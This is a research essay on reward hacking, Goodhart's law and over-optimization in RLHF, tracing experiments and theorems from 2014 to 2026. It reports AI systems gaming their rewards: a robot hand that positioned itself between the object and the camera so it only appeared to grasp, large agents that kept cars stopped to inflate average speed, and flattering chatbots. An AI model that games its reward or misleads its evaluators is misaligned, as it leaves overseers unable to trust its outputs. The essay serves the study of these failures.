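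Each variant calls for a different response. *Embedded Agency* treats the regressional kind as the easiest to handle, because an agent that knows how noisy its measure is can discount high scores. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate, since the measure may work well in every typical case and fail only when heavy optimization leads to unusual ones. A quantilizer offers some protection because it stays fairly close to typical actions. To address the causal kind, a designer has to know why the proxy and the goal are correlated, and further observations of the correlation may not reveal the reason. The adversarial kind requires something that actively manipulates the measure, and Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do that.

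The taxonomy makes the robustness claim more exact, because "any imperfect reward fails under pressure" describes some of the four variants better than others. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) later distinguished a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They proved that the form depends on how often very large errors occur.

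### Aiming for less than all human values

Some researchers who still wanted machines to learn values began to lower their aims. In a 2015 essay, Christiano distinguished *ambitious* value learning from *narrow* value learning. An ambitious learner infers what a person wants in the very long run, well enough to carry on without them, while a narrow learner infers what the person is trying to do at the moment, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. The narrow learner can avoid most moral questions, although it still has to learn that its user doesn't want to inconvenience people.

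In 2018 Christiano defined an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. By this definition, an assistant that buys tea for someone who wanted coffee has made a mistake but may still be aligned. The AI doesn't need a complete description of its operator's values at the start, as long as it is trying to help and can learn more. The definition shifts attention from the content of the reward to what the trained system is trying to do, but it leaves open how to produce a system that tries to do what its operator wants.

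Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, assembled a series of posts on value learning that began in late 2018. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah described the *specification problem* as how to define the behaviour we want from an AI system, even by a method that would need unlimited computing power. The natural alternative to writing a utility function by hand was to learn one from human behaviour, but Shah considered this difficult and "probably not what we should be aiming for".

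A comment beneath the post presents the two claims as an imaginary argument between two speakers. The first says that attempts to write down what we want keep failing because of Goodhart's law, and predicts that attempts using data will too. The second answers that the earlier attempts failed because value is complex, and that an instruction to consult the data avoids this problem, since a short instruction can refer to an enormous amount of detail. The first replies that the instruction isn't short, because somebody has to specify what counts as a human, how to interpret inconsistent behaviour and which of many possible goals lies behind it, and any mistake in those choices can be exploited. Shah said that the next four posts made almost exactly these points.

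In the same discussion, another reader doubted that there was a fixed target to learn, because people with different experiences would end up with different values. Shah replied that, if so, any plan for an AI to maximize the true human utility function would fail, whether or not the AI learned the function from behaviour.

### Why the emphasis moved

Three statements of the problem, two years apart, show how the wording changed.

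| | Soares and Fallenstein (2014) | Amodei and colleagues (2016) | Christiano (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aim | An agent that learns its operators' preferences and acts on them | A system that does the intended task without harmful surprises | An AI that is trying to do what its operator wants |
| The difficulty | Nobody can write out the operators' full intentions | The objective is wrong, too costly to check or badly learned | The AI may be trying to do something else |
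| Kind of system | Machines more intelligent than people | Current machine learning systems and their successors | Powerful AI systems |

The 2014 and 2018 statements are both about what an operator wants, while the 2016 statement starts with a task and a faulty objective. The framing therefore didn't move steadily from complex values to strong optimization.

Amodei and colleagues explained the change by saying they wanted problems "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the latest systems. They noted that work on reward hacking had so far been mostly theoretical, and described MIRI's research as more philosophical than their own and not much concerned with modern machine learning. They also expected the problems to grow as reinforcement learning improved, environments became more complex and systems gained autonomy. Shah's reason was that ambitious value learning looked too hard,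 even with unlimited computing power.

Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley wrote most of the new work, but they had links to the older discussion. Legg, who had argued with Yudkowsky about smiling faces in 2008, co-wrote the gridworlds paper. In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues thanked Dewey and Taylor for helpful discussions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, supported Christiano's part in that paper and the work on inverse reward design.

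None of these researchers said they were replacing the value-capture claim. Amodei and colleagues set aside extreme scenarios but did not say that human values were simple, and their remarks about common-sense constraints suggest they thought values were complex. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues still listed capturing "the human concept of a given task" among the main challenges. The newcomers also weren't the only ones to move towards simple tasks, since Yudkowsky was already using examples involving cauldrons and strawberries in May 2016.

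The need for publishable experiments probably contributed a great deal to this change, though that is an inference. To show that an agent has exploited its reward, researchers need a separate measure of what they wanted, like the hidden performance function in a gridworld. They can easily define one for a boat race, but it is impossible to do so for all human values. Researchers who want a clear result will therefore choose tasks with simple purposes, and when a reward fails on such a task, the complexity of human values can't explain the failure. The experiments of these years would have favoured the robustness claim even if the value-capture claim were entirely true.

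## 2017 to 2022: training on human feedback and the first measurements of over-optimization

### Judging behaviour instead of describing it

A year after *Concrete Problems*, two of its co-authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, helped develop a way to train agents without a written reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It isn't clear how to express either task in terms of a robot's sensor readings, and an agent trained on a rough approximation will often earn the reward without doing what people want.

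Their method relies on people being able to recognize good behaviour that they couldn't describe or demonstrate. Training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to score, so a reward model learns from a small sample of the person's judgements and scores the rest.

Christiano regarded this as the simplest plausible approach to alignment. People rate a system's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and training makes highly rated actions more common, so nobody has to specify the human utility function. He did not expect the simple version to be enough, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system that behaved well in training might later do harm too quickly for anyone to correct. Most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they were not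 interested in its deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic method working so that researchers could study its failures and build on it. He also thought much of the earlier work on alignment was necessary only if learning from people turned out to need far too much data.

### How RLHF works

Researchers later applied the method to language models. They start with a model that has already learned to imitate human writing, and then repeat three steps as often as they like:

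1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person says which is better.
2. A reward model learns to predict these choices.
3. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the second step, the reward model r gives each answer a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores, converts the difference between two numbers into a probability:

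P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points makes it 88%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of

loss = −log P(the answer the person chose is preferred to the other)

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model gave the chosen answer a 73% chance and 1.31 if it gave that answer only a 27% chance, so the loss is largest when the model is confidently wrong. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change it.

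In the third step, training raises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have given it. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, and β determines how heavily it counts. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model has become 500 times as likely to give a certain answer. The penalty is 0.1 × log 500, or about 0.62 points, and the reward model has to score the answer well above the alternatives to make up for it.

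*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty: it stops the model from settling on a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training. The second reason rests on part of the robustness claim, that the learned reward becomes unreliable far from its training data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) includes samples from a model trained without the penalty to write text that a sentiment model would score highly. The model wrote gibberish such as "easily easily easily!" and its average score was about 8. Adding a bonus for varied output did not fix the problem.

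### A backflip in under an hour

In the 2017 experiments, contractors watched pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons and no access to the true reward, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning agents that received it on eight simulated robotics tasks. The results on seven Atari games were more mixed, despite 5,500 comparisons for each. In Qbert, the agent trained by people never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing to train the agent.

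The researchers had no true reward to check against for their best-known result, in which they taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips. Using about 900 human comparisons that took less than an hour, they trained the robot to flip, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), they also spent two hours writing a backflip reward function by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant.

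The handwritten function is a few lines of code, so a passable backflip is not complex in Yudkowsky's sense of needing a long program, even though the right program is hard to find. The experiment showed that people can convey such a goal with little effort by judging examples, but it couldn't show that they can convey everything they value this way. Christiano and colleagues presented that as a long-term hope, writing that powerful systems might one day work "in the service of complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

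The same project produced an early example of an agent exploiting its judges. A robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people to judge depth. A better reward model would not have prevented the trick, because the people themselves had approved of it. The reward model predicts people's judgements, and those judgements are a proxy for what people want. (Chatbots that flatter their users later exposed the same weakness on a larger scale.)

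Another failure arose when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start. In the video game Pong, the reward model sometimes learned only part of the true reward, so the agent avoided losing points but did not try to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should keep giving feedback while the agent learns. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) supports this, reporting persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. These results are some evidence for Hibbard's 2004 idea of a recognizer that keeps relearning from people, at least while agents are weak and people can see what the agents are doing.

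### Summaries that people liked less

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summarizing Reddit posts. Researchers usually scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person, but these scores were a poor guide to quality. In an earlier attempt to use human feedback, the people paid to compare summaries had liked ones that copied sentences from the original, which the researchers considered poor. So Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. The labellers did so 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

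The resulting dataset had about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained using these comparisons to the ones written by Reddit users 61% of the time. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network and a rough measure of its size.) For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. Longer summaries explained part of the improvement but not most of it.

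The reward model had learned a good deal about summaries. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it described the wrong person doing something, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

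Stiennon and colleagues then tested the effect of optimizing more strongly against such a reward. They trained a series of summarizers against an earlier version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labellers compared the results with the users' own summaries. People liked the summaries more after light optimization but less after further optimization, even though the reward model predicted that they would keep liking them more. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

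This is strong evidence for the robustness claim, because the reward stayed the same throughout and the task was narrow. It doesn't show that learned rewards are worse than written ones, since quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when ROUGE was optimized instead, by picking the best of many samples. The reward learned from people was a better proxy and could withstand more optimization, but not an unlimited amount.

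### A small model preferred to a large one

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF on a far wider range of tasks. They started with OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which was efficient because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. They trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these rankings, and included the KL penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model".

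Ouyang and colleagues called the trained models InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the original's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour. Fine-tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in aligning existing models was then more cost-effective than training larger ones. They were also encouraged that the models followed some instructions in other languages and about computer code, although the fine-tuning had included very little of either.

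Conveying what people want from an answer had therefore turned out to be fairly easy. After the release of GPT-4, people publicly disputed whether such models refute the early arguments about complex values. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that they had aligned the models with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not with "human values" in any broader sense. Most of the labellers were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers also trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the labellers and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the remaining labellers' choices with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below the 72.4% they achieved for the labellers they were trained on, but all the labellers had been hired through the same process.

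Some of the models' faults probably came from the feedback. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the largest InstructGPT model answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned to reward hedging because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. They also told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, which they said was what they really cared about. It is therefore not surprising that the models usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm.

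### A reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimization precisely takes a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a reward model in place of people. This "gold" reward model was the 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, and they treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

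They optimized in two ways, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, whose average gold score they set to zero, these curves fit the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy (this β is not the strength of the KL penalty). Roughly, α is how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β is how strongly over-optimization lowers it.

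The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and the quality R is 1.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | True quality (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

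With these invented numbers, sampling 1,000 answers would go past the peak but lose very little, and it would take 24 million answers to undo all the improvement, because the KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* illustrates these values with a simpler procedure. If you keep sampling until an answer falls into a chosen category, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that category's probability. A KL divergence of 10 is therefore like requiring a kind of answer that the original model gives about once in 22,000 attempts.

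Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000. It then predicted their results up to n = 60,000 well, which is better evidence for it than a curve fitted afterwards. The reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

Individual results varied a lot around the averages. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a small proxy ranked a sponge highest. With 100, it ranked a tornado highest, scoring it almost four times as high as the sponge, while the gold model scored the tornado below zero. With 30,000, the proxy ranked a pothole highest, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

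### What delayed the decline

Larger proxies withstood optimization better. α and β changed smoothly enough with proxy size that the researchers could predict the highest gold score attainable with a proxy of a given size. For reinforcement learning, they could treat α as the same for every size and attribute all the benefit of a larger proxy to a smaller β. In the best-of-n example above, halving β to 0.125 would double the quality at the peak and move the peak from 147 samples to 24 million.

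More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the final quality, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it greatly.

The KL penalty was less useful than its role in RLHF would suggest. It let the language model reach a higher proxy score at any given distance from the starting model, but the gold score at that distance was no higher. Its effect on true quality was the same as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their particular settings. (Theorists later proved that when a reward's errors have heavy tails, a limit on KL divergence may give no protection.)

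They also considered what would happen if people kept supplying new comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues had recommended. If developers retrain the reward model between k equal stages of training, and α and β stay the same, the formula implies a gain of βd log k. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.5 for reinforcement learning, quality peaks at about 1.4 in a single stage, and covering the same distance in four stages would raise it to about 3.2. They derived this gain from the formula rather than from an experiment, and they expected the result to break down if the stages became too short.

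Gao and colleagues interpreted their results using the four variants of Goodhart's law. They attributed part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to the regressional variant. They attributed the decline in quality mainly to the extremal variant, because the simple noise they analysed would not make quality fall, whereas optimization produced answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. On this reading, the smaller β of larger reward models means that they are more robust. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the curves might not hold for systems that could deliberately manipulate their reward.

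The main limitation is that the gold model is only a stand-in for people. The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. The robot hand was an example of the second gap. The proxies and the gold model were also the same kind of network, so they might share mistakes that people would notice. Still, Stiennon and colleagues had seen a similar rise and fall when people judged the outputs.

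*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and found that the best achievable performance grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Past a certain point, allowing more optimization brings no benefit without more data. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of M, doubling the useful amount of optimization requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

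### Nine flawed rewards and some sudden drops

Gao and colleagues varied how long they optimized. Earlier that year, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) had examined what happens when the agent becomes more capable. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards for agents in four simulated environments: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during the COVID pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing an Atari game. Some of the rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights, while others measured the wrong thing or measured the right thing in too few places. The researchers then trained neural networks of very different sizes on each reward and scored the results with a separate true reward.

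In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true reward depended on average journey time, but the proxy used average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the other cars, while large networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road. For example, suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and another is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone drives at 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If it stays stopped and the others drive at 30, the average rises to 28.6, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

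For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases it fell abruptly, when networks above a certain size adopted a different strategy. Pan and colleagues called these abrupt changes *phase transitions*. For the other four proxies, larger networks did not lower the true reward. In one version of the Atari game, the proxy rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also scored more points under the game's own rules. So the study supports the robustness claim for some imperfect rewards but not for "any" imperfect reward, at least over the range of sizes it tested. Training time also mattered, since with another flawed reward in the same game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

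Two of the failures came from values that the proxy left out. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which was good for public health and the economy but politically damaging because few people were visibly ill yet, and the proxy ignored that damage. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk by using more insulin, which made the treatment more expensive than a poor patient might choose. Either failure could count as a case of missing content or of too much optimization, since the smaller networks had the same incomplete reward and did less harm.

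Agents exploited differences between the proxy and the true reward even when the two generally agreed. In most cases, the two were strongly and positively correlated across an agent's behaviour, though the correlation was somewhat weaker after training than near the start.

These results appear to conflict with one of Gao and colleagues' findings. When they compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one did not over-optimize more than the smaller one, and its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But they tested only two sizes, and both models could already write competently at the start. Pan and colleagues' networks varied in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000 and had to learn their strategies during training. Size may have mattered much more in those experiments because a network can't adopt a harmful strategy that it is too small to learn.

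Pan and colleagues concluded that designers would have to specify rewards more carefully as models grew, and that extrapolating from past trends would not be enough to keep systems safe. If behaviour can change abruptly, good results from a small model are weak evidence about a larger one. They proposed a monitor that would compare other agents with a trusted agent of moderate ability and flag any whose behaviour was suspiciously different. They tested several such monitors on five of their tasks. Each monitor had less than a 60% chance on at least one task of ranking a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a good one, compared with 50% for guessing.

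## 2020 to 2026: theorems on when an imperfect reward is safe

Experiments like those of Gao and Pan can only test particular rewards. From 2020, other researchers tried to prove general results about when optimizing a flawed reward does harm. Their conclusions depend heavily on what they assume about the flaw and about how hard the system optimizes.

### Leaving something out when resources are limited

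*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), first presented in 2020, turned Russell's remark about omitted variables into a theorem. In its model, a state of the world s is a list of L attributes, and people's utility U(s) rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum level bᵢ. The robot's proxy depends on only J < L of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

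Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, none of which can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy is the sum of only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, so utility is 16. The robot could raise utility to its maximum of 20 by moving all four to 5. But the proxy would then be only 10, and the robot can raise it to 14.1 by increasing revenue and engagement further and letting diversity and well-being fall to zero. Utility is then also 14.1, less than at the start.

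Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy reward omits is at its minimum in that state. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase the proxy reward.

Their main theorem concerns when this does harm. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set

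{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is *compact*. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because extra revenue eventually stops making up for lost well-being. The theorem states that the condition holds if and only if every proxy that omits something can be made as costly as you like. For any u and any omitted attribute k, there is a level B such that, if bₖ is below B, full optimization leaves utility at u or lower.

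This result combines the value-capture and robustness claims, because the harm requires both a value missing from the proxy and a robot that never stops optimizing. In the example, optimizing the same proxy at first raised utility from 16 to 20, so the missing value alone did not cause the harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest remedies that don't involve listing everything people value. If the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, a suitable proxy rises only when utility does. People can also keep replacing the proxy, if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that combining the two leads to the best possible state if people always choose the right attributes for the next proxy. Neth objects that choosing them requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility, and that people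 who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

### When the floor is high enough

Neth also argues that compactness is the wrong condition. Suppose utility is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, which cannot be negative and are limited by resources to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A robot that maximizes happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. Utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it started at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not determine whether optimizing the proxy is worse than doing nothing. The theorem guarantees harm only if beauty can fall far enough, and in this example beauty cannot fall below zero.

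Compactness is also too strict, because it rules out every utility function with a lower limit. A proxy can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth instead proposes a condition, *Actual Balance*, which requires that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and that every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. When it holds, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. It holds at (3, 3), where no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but not at (2, 2). A weaker condition, *Minimal Balance*, requires only that at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in the best possible states. It implies that optimizing the proxy misses the best outcome, which in this example is worth 6.64. By this measure, it would be worth giving up as much as 2.39 units of utility to find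 and maximize the true goal instead.

These conditions are easier to accept than compactness, but they assume much of the conclusion. Actual Balance assumes that losing the omitted feature entirely would be worse than the status quo. This is plausible if the proxy leaves out human survival, but much less so if it leaves out a minor convenience.

### Almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues made no assumptions about resources. They asked whether raising a proxy could ever lower the true reward. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions, and J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the average totals it earns under two reward functions. The two rewards are *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ for which

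J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the first reward and lowers the second. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

By this definition, a proxy can sometimes leave something out without harm. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, and the proxy pays 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, no set of rooms scores higher on the proxy than a set that is worth more. A proxy that pays only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together.

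If the robot can act at random, even the two-room proxy is hackable. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and nothing else scores 0.6 on the proxy and does work worth 0.6. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time scores lower, at 0.5, but does work worth 1.5.

The general proof treats a policy's average total reward as the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy leads to it. Across random policies, these frequencies can vary smoothly in every direction. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is the same for every policy, some small change in the frequencies will raise one and lower the other. Two rewards are therefore unhackable over all random policies only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same score. The same is true for the set of nearly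 optimal policies and for the set of nearly deterministic ones. With a finite set of policies, some useful proxy is always unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward.

### Does a narrow reward have to contain broad values?

Skalse and colleagues applied this to rewards for narrow tasks. If people's broad values are the true reward, a reward for washing dishes is a proxy that ranks some policies differently, so it is hackable. They said this suggests that rewards "must instead encode broad human values, or risk being hacked", and that encoding those values might be intractable.

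If this is right, the robustness claim depends on the value-capture claim after all, even for simple tasks. A reward could withstand optimization only if it included everything people value, so robustness would be hard to achieve because those values are complex. In 2007, Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion about wishes, without a theorem.

The theorem offers only limited support for this conclusion. It covers every possible policy, while training reaches very few of them, and a single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order is enough to make a reward hackable. The definition also includes harmless cases in which the specified reward falls while the true reward rises. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle score badly on dishes while solving climate change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledged that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will happen.

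The definition also ignores the size of the error. In the cleaning example, a proxy that gives 0.99 for cleaning the kitchen and one that gives 0.01 are both hackable. The first could do hardly any damage, but under the second a robot could skip the kitchen and still come within 0.01 of the top score. A perfect optimizer would clean all three rooms under either proxy, since both are highest when all three are clean.

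The theorem also gives no reason to prefer broad rewards to narrow ones. By its standard, a reward that captured 99% of human values would still be hackable unless it ranked every policy exactly as the true reward does. The result supports restricting the available policies or limiting optimization more than it supports encoding broader values. Skalse and colleagues recommended both restrictions. They also suggested using learned rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment.

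The environment can make a small error much worse. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can go from an instrumental goal to a terminal goal with reward M, but it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy mistakenly gives a reward of M/20 for every step at the instrumental goal, where the true reward is −1. Suppose M is 10,000 and a full round takes 1,000 steps. Reaching the terminal goal then yields an average of about 10 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal yields 500 per step under the proxy. An agent that maximizes the proxy will therefore stay there forever. Optimization leads directly to this error, unlike the one in the example of the dishwashing robot that solves climate change.

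### Rare errors and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the KL penalty in RLHF. They wrote the proxy reward as

U = V + X

where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. Their results depend on how common extreme errors are. X has a *heavy tail* if, for every a > 0, eᵃˣP(X > x) grows without limit as x increases. In other words, extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns have heavy tails, while a bell curve has a light one.

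"Catastrophic Goodhart" (2024) proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the starting model below ε. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the starting model but occasionally gives an answer with an extremely high proxy reward. If the heavy tail comes from error in the proxy and the true value is light-tailed, the gain in true value approaches zero as the KL divergence does.

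To see why, suppose a model gives answers with an error above t with probability 10/t. This adds about 10 or more to the average score, however large t is. The table shows the approximate KL divergence if errors above t originally had probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail), or if errors originally followed a standard bell curve.

| Error threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, bell curve |
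|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 5 million |

With the heavy tail, rarer and more extreme errors can raise the average by the same amount with less KL divergence, so the penalty pushes the model towards them. With the bell curve, adding 10 to the average requires a KL divergence of at least 50, and shifting the whole curve achieves that minimum.

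Light-tailed errors can be harmless. If the error is independent of true value and has a light enough tail, as with a bell curve, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises average true value without limit. This is a counterexample to the claim that any imperfect reward fails under enough optimization pressure. The result doesn't depend on how complex human values are, because rewards for both simple and complicated tasks could have either light-tailed or heavy-tailed errors.

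The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies exist but does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues thought ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence, which might allow true value to rise as well. They considered failure more likely if developers fixed a maximum KL divergence. Capping the reward would prevent this kind of failure but could cause others. For example, a trading program with a capped reward would have no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

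They also tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for word sequences that the larger model would score very highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13, and doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03.

This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that true quality eventually falls. According to Kwa and colleagues, errors are probably not independent of quality, so their reassuring theorem does not apply. For instance, a reward model might score very good and very bad answers perfectly but make large, light-tailed errors on mediocre ones. Even if these errors average zero, nearly all the highest scores will go to mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues also allowed that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than the open ones.

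### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

A different line of work assumes only that the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Laidlaw and co-authors proposed in 2025 that researchers measure this correlation on the behaviour of a *reference policy*, such as the model before further training. They defined reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and getting a lower true reward than the reference policy gets.

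Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, proved a guarantee for this setting. They put both rewards on a scale where the reference policy has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If P is the new policy's average proxy reward, then

true improvement ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy differs from the reference policy in how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. Suppose r is 0.8 and P is 1. If χ² is 1.25, true reward rises by at least 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. If χ² is 5, the lower bound is 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, so the same proxy score no longer guarantees any improvement.

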